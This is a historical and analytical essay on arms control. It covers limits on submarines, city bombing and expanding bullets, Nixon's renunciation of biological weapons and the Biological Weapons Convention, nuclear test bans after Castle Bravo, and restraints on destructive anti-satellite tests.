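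Scharre and Lamberth blame the failure of limits on submarine warfare on rules that submarines could not follow, and suggest that a complete ban might have worked better. Britain proposed a ban in 1922 and again in 1930, but other states refused because they wanted submarines. The military value of submarines blocked the simple rule and also caused the complicated one to fail, so it is difficult to treat a rule's clarity as separate from the weapon's military value.

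#### Bombing of cities

In 1899 governments also agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. They renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal, and aircraft were already beginning to make bombing practical. In the First World War German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain. The raids did little military damage but badly frightened the public and the government.

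When the Second World War began, President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany all agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily, and Poland managed only one air attack on Germany in return. Germany was much more careful with Britain, which could retaliate, and for almost a year both governments tried to bomb only military targets.

Factories, railways and ports were in or near cities, and bombers often missed. On 24 August 1940, German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and neither side could return to the earlier limits.

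This comparison is the best case for a clear rule. The same two governments feared both gas and the bombing of their cities, and could retaliate for either. A navigation error could start the bombing of cities, but nobody was likely to use gas by mistake. Under Legro's theory, it would also matter that Britain's air force was keen to bomb, while its army was not keen on gas. Both differences made bombing more likely than gas, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

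#### Expanding bullets

Expanding bullets flatten inside the body and make a larger wound. Governments banned them in 1899, and armies have mostly complied. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that these bullets are better than ordinary ones at stopping a person, which is why police forces use them. The ban therefore contradicts the simple rule that states give up only useless weapons. It fits Crootof's version of the rule better, because ordinary bullets work nearly as well.

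The ban also did little to restrict Britain, the country that objected most. Britain argued in 1899 that it needed expanding bullets to fight in its colonies, and it did not join the declaration until 1907. But as Watts points out, the declaration applied only to wars between its members, so Britain could sign it and still use the bullets in colonial wars.

#### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, and a rule against them would be just as simple. Scharre and Lamberth use the comparison to show how much military value matters, since nuclear-armed states have accepted limits on numbers and tests but not a ban. Crootof wrote in 2015 that a ban seemed out of reach. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons still fails her test for a successful ban, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

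Nuclear weapons and gas differ less in use than in possession. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and fear of retaliation in kind is at least part of the reason, as it was with gas in 1940. A weapon can be very useful as a threat even when using it would be foolish. Military value tends to appear in the lists as a single quantity, although a government might give up the right to use a weapon first long before it gives up the weapon.

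### Is military value read back from the outcome?

Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth agree that military value matters most, but they disagree about how much gas had. Watts thinks chemical weapons never offered enough advantage to count as effective, so their ban supports his theory. Crootof thinks they have proved useful in many situations, so she treats their ban as an exception to hers. Scharre and Lamberth say that gas would have added no significant advantage in the Second World War, but that forcing an enemy into masks is valuable in itself. If states had kept using gas, one could easily cite that value as the reason.

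Poison also fits Watts's criteria poorly. They imply that a weapon that can upset the political order should be hard to regulate, and poison has long been used to kill rulers, yet states have accepted a ban on it. Watts suggests that poison disrupted politics without disrupting open battle. That may be true, but he draws the distinction only after the case has failed to fit. He does concede that the theory has exceptions and that a weapon can have some features that favor regulation and others that hinder it.

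There are also too many factors for the number of cases. Crootof derives eight factors from nine kinds of weapons and warfare, and does not say how much each should count. At least one factor on the merged list of twelve could explain almost any outcome.

A fairer test would use only what governments believed before they knew the result. Between the wars, airpower enthusiasts expected bombing cities to break an enemy's will quickly, and Britain built a large bomber force partly on that theory. They were wrong about morale, but their belief helps to explain why the bombers were ready. Expectations of gas fell after 1918 because governments had watched it fail to win the war for four years. In both cases, what governments expected from the weapon seems to have mattered more than what it could really do.

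Even governments' expectations of gas are hard to infer from their behaviour alone. Governments that stored tens of thousands of tons of it probably thought it had some value, but they may have wanted it only as a deterrent, not for use in battle. War plans and staff studies could distinguish these motives if officials wrote them before the decision they are supposed to explain.

Part of gas's military value can be judged in advance, because it depends heavily on whether the people under attack have masks and can retaliate. Ethiopian soldiers in 1935 and Syrian civilians eight decades later had few masks and little means of retaliating, and an observer could have known that before the first attack. Military value therefore has some predictive use, but only when it is assessed for a particular pair of opponents. The lists treat it as a fixed property of the weapon, which makes it hard to explain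 why a government that would not use gas on one enemy used it on another.

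## Secret programs and early renunciation: biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned germ weapons along with gas, although no army had yet used them on a modern battlefield. Poland suggested the addition, as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson recounts in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (1969). In 1972 governments agreed to ban possession as well. One army had used germ weapons repeatedly by then, but no attack had shown the public what they could do, as Ypres had for gas and Hiroshima had for nuclear weapons.

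### Japan's attacks in China

Japan spread disease among Chinese soldiers and civilians in a series of attacks from 1940. The army's Unit 731, based in occupied Manchuria, also killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. Estimates of deaths from the attacks range from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

Few people outside China noticed Japan's biological attacks. Epidemics were common in a country at war, so an attack could pass for a natural outbreak. When the Chinese government accused Japan in 1942, Allied officials thought the evidence inconclusive. Unit 731 destroyed most of its buildings and records in 1945, and the American occupation authorities then protected its scientists from prosecution in return for their results. In 1949 the Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese for the attacks and experiments, but Western governments dismissed the trial as propaganda.

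The gas attacks of the First World War showed rival armies a weapon they could copy and turned the public against it. Japan's germ attacks gave American weapons scientists some data, but they led to no public campaign against such weapons because hardly anyone knew about the attacks.

### Arming against a program that barely existed

Britain, Canada and the United States started biological weapons programs largely because they believed Germany had one. They had some grounds for this. German agents had infected Allied horses and mules in the First World War, and in 1934 a British journalist published documents that supposedly described secret German trials in the London Underground and the Paris Metro. Experts doubted the documents, but British officials soon began to study germ warfare. Britain was working on germ weapons by 1940 and the United States by 1942. Before the Normandy landings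 in 1944, the Allies prepared more than a million doses of a vaccine in case Germany used such weapons.

After the war, Allied investigators found that the German research their governments had been trying to match was small and mostly defensive, and that Hitler had forbidden offensive work. Fear of Germany was the main motive for Britain's program, but reports about Japan also motivated the Allies.

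In the arms-race game, a state that wrongly believes its rival has armed makes the same choice as it would if the belief were true. This mistake is especially hard to correct with germ weapons. A small laboratory is easy to hide, so the Allies' failure to find a program did not reassure them that none existed.

### Secret trials in the Pacific

The United States kept its program after the war and by the late 1960s had several germ weapons ready for use. Meselson says in the PBS interview *Dr. Matthew Meselson* that Americans also staged about 200 mock attacks around the country with simulated agents. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) quotes a description of such tests in the New York subway and at Washington's National Airport.

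The program more or less culminated in 1968, when the army tested its stockpiled weapons on caged animals aboard ships in the Pacific. The ships had waited several years at Pearl Harbor because the White House was reluctant to give permission. Meselson told PBS that, according to published accounts, the weapons worked as planned and could have killed large numbers of people.

The trials were a successful demonstration intended only for the American government. Meselson does not know whether the Soviet government heard about them, though he assumes its spies probably did. The United States gave up the weapons a year later.

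### Nixon's decision

On 30 April 1969, Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defense secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. Wampler's guide to the declassified papers shows that Laird expected growing criticism of the weapons programs, which the Vietnam War had already made controversial. Morton Halperin, an arms control theorist who had joined the National Security Council staff, supported the request.

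In October the National Security Council's staff prepared a top-secret paper that summarized the choices and recorded where each part of the government stood. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, were the only possible supporters of an offensive program.

| Choice | Position of the agencies |
|---|---|
| Keep a full range of germ weapons | All opposed, except possibly the Joint Chiefs |
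| Keep only weapons meant to disable people | None in favour, except possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Do research for both attack and defence | None in favour, except possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Do research for defence only | All in favour, except the Joint Chiefs |

The staff accepted that a small amount of a germ weapon could infect people over a very large area, but doubted that the United States would ever have a reason to use one. Detecting an attack and preparing a reply would take time, and the reply would take more time to make anyone ill. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make germ weapons redundant. The staff concluded that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Weapons meant only to disable might help against a poor country that could not defend itself or retaliate, but the staff thought using them would be very damaging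 politically.

Meselson told PBS it was a myth that Americans gave up biological weapons because they thought them ineffective. He called it a good myth, because people who believe it are less likely to want the weapons. The staff paper partly supports him, since it treats the weapons as powerful, but it also calls them relatively unreliable and uncontrollable, so doubts about performance played some part.

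Little about biological weapons remained in dispute when Nixon met the National Security Council on 18 November. The minutes, as described in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, deal mainly with chemical weapons. A week later Nixon renounced all biological weapons, including those meant only to disable, and asked for plans to dispose of the stocks. The council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) limited research to defence but allowed work on "offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it. Nixon kept chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack. The staff thought retaliating with gas could at least force the attacker's troops into masks and protective clothing, and they saw no comparable use for germs.

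The United States renounced germ weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union did. In the 1946 talks on nuclear weapons, neither side would disarm first, but the United States could give up germ weapons alone because it had a large nuclear arsenal. Even if the Soviet Union kept its germ weapons, the United States could still threaten terrible nuclear retaliation.

### Why pioneer a cheap weapon for others?

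Meselson's other argument was about what other countries would learn. In 1963, while working for the government's arms control agency, he visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland. He asked why the army was making anthrax, and an officer answered that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson recalls deciding that a "super cheap strategic weapon" was the last thing the United States should want, because the country was better off if weapons able to destroy a country stayed too expensive for almost everyone else.

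In terms of the earlier illustration, American research on germ weapons would raise a poorer country's chance of success and lower its costs. The United States would gain little because it already had nuclear weapons. Meselson told PBS that nobody had developed a germ weapon without a massive effort, but that the effort was still very small compared with a nuclear program.

Meselson had already made much the same case in a paper of September 1969. He wrote that the main American interest was to keep other nations from acquiring lethal germ weapons, and that these would be the obvious substitute if the Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. He also thought that American testing might have made other countries unsure of American intentions, and that a binding promise not to use the weapons first would reassure them.

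Meselson had direct access to the White House through Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, who had been his friend at Harvard and asked him for papers on the subject. There is less evidence that Meselson's argument about imitation persuaded Nixon. Meselson says it was one of the main arguments in the papers that went to the president, but he never met Nixon and does not claim to know his motives. The argument does not appear in the October staff summary. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon publicly attributed the decision to the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Neither he nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

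Politics mattered as well. Wampler reports that Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this. A few months later the government had to decide whether to give up toxins too, poisons that living things produce but chemists can sometimes make. Nixon gave them up regardless of how they were made. According to Meselson, Kissinger told him that Nixon cared about only one section of Meselson's paper, on the president's authority and credibility. It quoted an editorial writer who had asked how a president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism.

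The low military value of germ weapons is therefore the best-documented reason for the decision, followed by the desire to answer critics. The danger of teaching others to make these weapons probably also contributed, since Kissinger had Meselson's papers, but the declassified record does not show how much.

The argument about imitation also had a weakness by 1969, because the United States had already done most of the pioneering work. When it ended the program, it announced which germs and weapons it had developed. Stopping could prevent further discoveries and keep the United States from setting an example, but other governments would still have the knowledge they had already gained.

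### A treaty without inspectors

In August 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time. Only Canada had supported the British draft when Nixon endorsed it in November. In 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in 1975.

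Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, make or keep biological weapons. They may keep germs for peaceful or protective purposes, so the same stock can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intent. Meselson also points to a loophole in the convention, which does not forbid members from building facilities that could make weapons later.

The convention has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues note that members are supposed to deal with suspected violations by consulting and cooperating with one another. They can also complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

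Nixon could give up biological weapons unilaterally because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet germ attack. For the same reason, Soviet cheating seemed less serious in 1972, which made a treaty without inspectors easier to accept. The Soviet government had also long resisted foreign inspectors, so insisting on them would probably have meant no treaty.

### The Soviet program under the convention

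The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official sponsors, expanded its weapons program while the treaty was coming into force. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that concealed much of the work. Leitenberg (2005) writes in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* that the violation began as soon as the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, and that it came to light only between 1989 and 1992. The most important witnesses were two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik, who reached Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who reached the United States in 1992.

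In 1992 Russia gave an official account of the Soviet program. According to Meselson, it acknowledged that the Soviets had known they were far behind the Americans in 1969, and described large plants that stood ready to make weapons if Moscow ordered them. He offers several possible motives:

- Soviet leaders thought the American renunciation was a trick to freeze them in second place.
- They believed the Americans had stopped, but wanted germ weapons as a hedge against weaknesses elsewhere in their forces.
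- The program ran on without much review from the top, as the American one had done for 15 years.

Meselson finds the last of these motives somewhat appealing but says that nobody knows. Letting Soviet leaders see that the American program had ended might have helped if they feared a trick, but if they wanted a hedge, it would have made the weapons more attractive, because only they would have had them.

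There is some evidence for the fear of a trick. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet program, along with the room that American policy left for studying offensive uses. The CIA's stock was still secret when the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, so it cannot explain that decision, but its disclosure may have helped Soviet officials justify continuing. If they sincerely believed that the United States still had a weapons program, they were repeating the Allies' mistake about Germany.

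### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed between 66 and 300 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. The authorities seized the doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a secret weapons plant, and the CIA asked Meselson to help assess the evidence.

The United States raised the matter with the Soviet government in 1980 and received the same explanation about meat. The convention gave it no right to inspect. For much of the 1980s, Meselson considered the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city, and they found that most of the victims had been downwind of a military site on a single day. Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson* summarises his conclusion that the plant had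 released the anthrax by accident.

The accident was a demonstration, but outsiders disagreed for thirteen years about what it had exposed. The United States spent more on biological defence in the 1980s but did not resume making biological weapons, as the reasoning of 1969 would predict. A Soviet program did not make germ weapons any more useful to a country that had nuclear ones.

### Did renunciation fail, or only verification?

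If Nixon's purpose was to make the Soviet Union stop, renunciation failed, because the Soviets signed the convention and then built a larger program than the United States had ever had. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, also made biological weapons in the 1980s. Nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary for the United States, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the American example gave it no other way to deter its enemies.

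Wasil and colleagues say the lack of verification undermined the convention. They are right that the treaty gave its members no way to find the Soviet program, but a better treaty may not have been available. Soviet leaders who were planning to cheat would not have agreed to inspections thorough enough to catch them. The realistic alternative in 1972 was probably no ban on possession, in which case the Soviet Union could have built the same plants legally.

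Meselson thinks that many countries would have had vigorous programs if the United States had continued its own, and that it could not have asked them to stop while running one itself. Nobody can test the first claim directly. Bain and Cirincione (2006) reported that fewer states had biological weapons programs than fifteen years earlier, but their comparison starts around 1991, long after Nixon's decision, and the end of the Cold War could account for much of the decline. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban among the most successful arms control agreements despite the violations. The evidence on use supports their judgment better than the evidence on possession, since no army is known to have fought with these weapons on any scale since 1945.

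Renunciation achieved most of what one country could achieve alone. It ended the American program with little loss of military strength and made the convention possible, but it provided no way to verify that other countries had stopped. In the 1990s, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added monitoring, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials doubted that the protocol could detect cheating and worried that it would expose defensive research and companies' confidential information.

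Meselson thinks the worry about companies was exaggerated. He recalls that the drug industry's trade association did not ask the firms' chief executives before opposing factory visits. Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, told him that he would welcome inspection of factories, though not of research laboratories. That is one executive's opinion, and it reached Meselson only after the United States had pulled out. Factory visits also would not have settled the officials' first objection, because they are unlikely to reveal weapons research in a secret laboratory.

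### Warnings that draw attention

A government that warns about a weapon also tells its enemies that the weapon might work. One document suggests that this happened with al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, wrote to its military chief, Mohammed Atef, that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them.

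The memorandum came from one of two computers that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul after the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller said they had been stolen from Atef's office, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa\`ida's Anthrax Program*. Other files described a program that Atef and Zawahiri started in May 1999, a month after the memorandum, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

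American leaders were issuing such warnings, and the dates fit Zawahiri's account. The 9/11 Commission found that President Clinton's speeches on terrorism focused especially on chemical and biological weapons and on non-state groups. If Zawahiri meant what he wrote, the warnings served as a demonstration even though no weapon was shown, because they led him to believe that success was likely and cheap and that his enemy was afraid.

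But Zawahiri was writing to a colleague whose support he needed, and the enemy's fear was a persuasive argument whether or not it had given him the idea. The group's interest in weapons of mass destruction was older than the memorandum. Harmouch (2026) attributes its program to a "longstanding ambition", and Osama bin Laden had told an interviewer in December 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. The warnings may have directed a general ambition towards biological weapons, or hurried a decision the group would have made anyway.

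The memorandum is good evidence that one leader noticed the warnings and used them to argue for a program. It doesn't show whether the program would have existed without them or how other groups reacted. The warnings also seem to have misled him about how easy the work would be, since al-Qaeda never produced a usable biological weapon.

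## Tests that harm bystanders: fallout and space debris

The Soviet government could deny the anthrax accident at Sverdlovsk for years because the victims were its own citizens and it held their medical records. A test that harms people in other countries is much harder to hide, and it gives those countries a reason to object whatever they think of the weapon. Nuclear tests in the open air caused such harm by spreading radioactive fallout, and tests of missiles that destroy satellites cause it by leaving debris in orbit. Some of the states responsible eventually accepted limits, though these mostly restricted how they tested.

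### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Castle Bravo test. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) puts the yield at 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The planners had expected 6 megatons. The usual explanation is that one form of lithium in the fuel, which the designers had thought nearly inert, added greatly to the explosion, but the details of the mistake are still classified. Because the bomb went off at ground level, it threw up huge amounts of radioactive coral. Debris fell over 7,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Museum. A Soviet test in 1961 was more than three times as powerful but produced much less fallout because its fireball never touched the ground.

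Fallout forced the Americans to evacuate 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 of their own servicemen. It also covered the 23 crewmen of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area. The US Navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect anyone's health. The US government had told the public only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year, and it might have kept the accident quiet if it had affected only the islanders and servicemen. But on 14 March the *Lucky Dragon* returned to port with a sick crew.

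After that, the United States could not control what people learned about the bomb, because anyone who could analyse the fallout could work out part of its design. Japan had no atomic secrecy rules, so the composition of the ash became public, although American specialists had refused to give it to the fishermen's doctors. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London, used Japanese data to work out that most of the bomb's energy came from fission, which made the bomb far dirtier than the public had realised.

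One of the fishermen died in September, and in January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests. Marshall Islanders exposed to Bravo received no compensation until the mid-1960s. In December 2026, governments agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but put off creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

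In April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. The Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests near their homes, or at least to make them safer. The United States called their suggestions "eminently reasonable" but kept testing in the islands until 1958.

On 30 April, two months after the worst accident in the history of American testing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected any moratorium despite the protests, the National Security Archive reports. They believed that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use a halt to catch up, by breaking the agreement when it was ready. They conceded that a moratorium might bring political benefits but expected them to be brief.

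### Why harm to others changes the bargain

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each gain 20 units from testing in the open air and 16 from testing underground, which is more awkward and expensive. Each state's open-air tests also do 3 units of harm to each of them. These numbers are invented.

| | B tests underground | B tests in the open air |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests underground** | A 16, B 16 | A 13, B 17 |
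| **A tests in the open air** | A 17, B 13 | A 14, B 14 |

Each state gains 1 by testing in the open air instead of underground, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both test in the open air and get 14 each. If they agreed to test underground, each would get 16. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, but the concession is small because each state keeps most of what it wants from testing. Under a ban on all tests, each would give up the whole 16, which makes sense only if it values stopping its rival's tests even more.

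Protest can change the result. If criticism from injured countries and its own voters lowers a state's payoff from open-air testing by more than 1, the state is better off testing underground even if its rival doesn't. Cheating is also less of a worry, because other countries can detect fallout or debris for themselves.

This example treats a state's gain from testing as independent of its rival's. In practice, much of the gain comes from getting ahead, so a state that thinks it is behind may put up with a lot of criticism to finish its tests.

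### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Opposition to testing grew as scientists found fallout far from the test sites. The main worry was strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission that the body stores in bone because it resembles calcium. Children took it in through milk. In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations an appeal against testing from more than 9,000 scientists. The same year Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, estimated that every megaton exploded would eventually kill about 10,000 people. Researchers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth that December and found that the strontium-90 in them had risen with the testing.

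The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear testing in March 1958, just after finishing a series. The United States and Britain completed their own series and stopped that autumn, when the three governments began talks in Geneva. None of them tested between early November 1958 and the end of August 1961, although no treaty required this and there were no inspectors.

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961 with almost no warning, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. The Soviets must have prepared at least some of their tests while the moratorium was still in force, which is roughly what the Joint Chiefs had warned about in 1954. But Soviet, American and British tests had produced no fallout for almost three years, and the United States kept its lead.

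### Fallout, Cuba and China

The Geneva talks stalled over underground tests, because instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake and the Soviet government regarded inspection as spying. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would need no inspectors. The Soviet Union refused, but on 5 August 1963 it signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which had almost the same terms.

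Fallout alone cannot explain the change, since people knew roughly as much about it in August 1962 as they did the following summer. The Cuban missile crisis came in between. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before Khrushchev agreed to remove them. In his letter to Khrushchev of 28 October, at the end of the crisis, Kennedy named a test ban among the subjects that deserved priority. In December Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year, which would have made a ban on underground tests possible. The Americans wanted eight to ten and later came down to seven, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

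The crisis seems to have made both leaders want an agreement of some kind. In Jervis's terms, it made an arms race look more harmful. But they still did not trust each other enough to accept a complete ban. The other agreement of that summer, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, did not limit any weapons.

Relations between the Soviet Union and China had also collapsed, so Khrushchev no longer had much reason to respect China's objections to a test ban. Chinese and Soviet delegations were quarrelling in Moscow when the American and British negotiators arrived in July 1963. Kennedy hoped to go further and told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese bomb program or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested.

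If the treaty was meant to stop China, it failed. China and France both refused to sign. China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980, while France continued its own until 1974. More than 100 other states joined, and any of them that later built a bomb would have to test it underground, as India did.

In his address to the nation on 26 July 1963, Kennedy gave four reasons for the treaty: lower tension, less fallout, a check on the spread of nuclear weapons, and some limit on the arms race. He was trying to win support, so the speech is weak evidence of which reasons mattered most. The timing suggests that Cuba and China were the main reasons Moscow accepted an offer in 1963 that it had turned down in 1962. Both superpowers also had less to lose from the treaty because they had just finished their largest series of tests.

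Fallout better explains why the treaty was proposed at all. Without fallout, governments would have had little reason to treat atmospheric tests as worse than underground ones, except that atmospheric tests were easier to detect. The treaty's text supports this, since it prohibits even an underground test if radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing state's borders, but allows one whose debris falls only on that state's own people. The National Security Archive says that the Bravo test helped start the movement that ultimately led to the treaty. That is fair, although the treaty came nine years later and other events contributed a good deal.

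### Testing moves underground

The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty in return for promises that included a vigorous program of underground tests, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. As IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes, the nuclear states kept testing underground to continue developing new weapons. Countries have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests, about three-quarters of them underground. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to 40,000 in 1986.

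The treaty did much more for public health. By the mid-1960s nuclear tests had nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the northern hemisphere's air, but the level then began to fall. This probably weakened the campaign for a full ban, because parents who had worried about strontium in milk had less reason to worry about an explosion deep under Nevada. The next limit came in 1974, when the two superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

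### The comprehensive ban in December 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions everywhere. All five of the original nuclear powers had stopped testing by the time it opened for signature. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The end of the Cold War had more to do with their stopping than fallout did.

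The treaty is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it on 7 July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a notice from CTBTO, the organization that monitors nuclear tests. But the treaty takes effect only once 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

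States have mostly behaved as if the treaty were in force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and none had taken place by late September 2026.

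The United States has also accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020, which China denies. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the seismic evidence inconclusive and warns that an American test would probably set off a chain of others. Russia has said it would respond. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated this in November and urged every nuclear power to keep its moratorium (Kashevarova, *Ульянов*, 2026).

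Such imitation could cause the United States to lose more than it gained from testing. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, found that specialists agreed other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out more than half of all nuclear tests, so it has the most data and the least to learn from new ones. In 1954 the Joint Chiefs saw the American lead as a reason to keep testing, but it is now an argument against resuming.

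The alleged Chinese test, if it happened, was so small and well contained that it harmed no one abroad and left little for foreign sensors to detect. Critics of such tests cannot point to injuries abroad, so they have to rely on the treaty and the fear of an arms race, neither of which has moved public opinion as fallout did.

### Four tests against satellites

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The radiation damaged several satellites, including American ones and Britain's first. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in space, but it does not cover a missile that destroys a satellite by crashing into it.

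Such a collision breaks the satellite into thousands of fragments, each moving fast enough to wreck another satellite. How long they stay up depends largely on altitude. At 250 kilometres, air drags most of them down within weeks or months, while above 800 kilometres many remain for decades.

| Test | Altitude (km) | Tracked pieces | Fate of the debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 11 January 2007 | About 860 | More than 3,500 | Most still in orbit |
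| United States, 20 February 2008 | About 250 | About 175 | Gone within two years |
| India, 27 March 2019 | About 280 | About 130 | Gone after about three years |
| Russia, 15 November 2021 | About 480 | About 1,800 | Most gone within a few years |

The counts are approximate and leave out pieces too small to track, which are far more numerous.

China's test was the first of its kind since the American one of 1985, and it left more debris than any other event in orbit. No rule against debris existed yet, but the tests that followed were less harmful. The next two imitated China's in that they showed a similar capability. The United States hit a satellite that was already falling, and said it wanted to keep the satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground. India chose a low orbit and predicted that the debris would be gone in weeks, although the impact threw some pieces much higher. China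 kept testing this type of missile but didn't destroy any more satellites.

Russia then carried out its test in a higher orbit, and the debris forced the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, to shelter in their spacecraft. Nuclear fallout also harmed the countries that produced it, but seldom as quickly or as publicly.

### The American pledge

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. In December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on other states to make the same commitment. China and Russia voted against and India abstained. About three dozen states had made the pledge by the end of 2023. Most had never had such a missile, and the United States was the only one of the four countries in the table that had joined.

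China and Russia objected that the resolution left states free to develop and keep the weapons, and that the United States had already finished the tests it needed. They had an interest in saying so, but they were right on both points. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that a ban would benefit every state active in space. If destructive tests are of so little use, the United States gave up very little by making its pledge.

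The United States has kept its promise so far. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* observed in October 2026 that the country had not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, but that this restraint had never become law, so a later government could drop it. The other three countries that had tested such missiles did not repeat their tests in the three years after the UN vote. It's hard to credit the pledge for their restraint, because none of them had accepted it and each had already shown that its missile worked.

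Competition over the weapons themselves has sped up. CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) reports that the United States acknowledged in September 2026 that it was operating weapons in orbit. By December, Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) was describing a new phase of military rivalry there. The 2022 pledge does not forbid states from putting weapons in orbit. Scharre and Lamberth counted anti-satellite weapons as a case of restraint in deployment, but that judgment now looks out of date if the American weapons can attack satellites.

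### The way of testing or the weapon

The 1963 treaty and the 2022 pledge both restrain a harmful way of testing, and they were possible largely because states had another way to test that was nearly as good. Physicists could use laboratories and underground tests to learn much of what they had learned from explosions in the air, and missile crews can aim at an empty point in space instead of a satellite.

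Restricting how a weapon is tested can still slow its development if the permitted tests are a poor substitute. The very largest bombs were impractical to test underground. A country without satellites to shoot at, or without instruments to judge a near miss, might find a debris-free anti-satellite test unconvincing. But the most important states had already run the restricted tests before the limits took effect.

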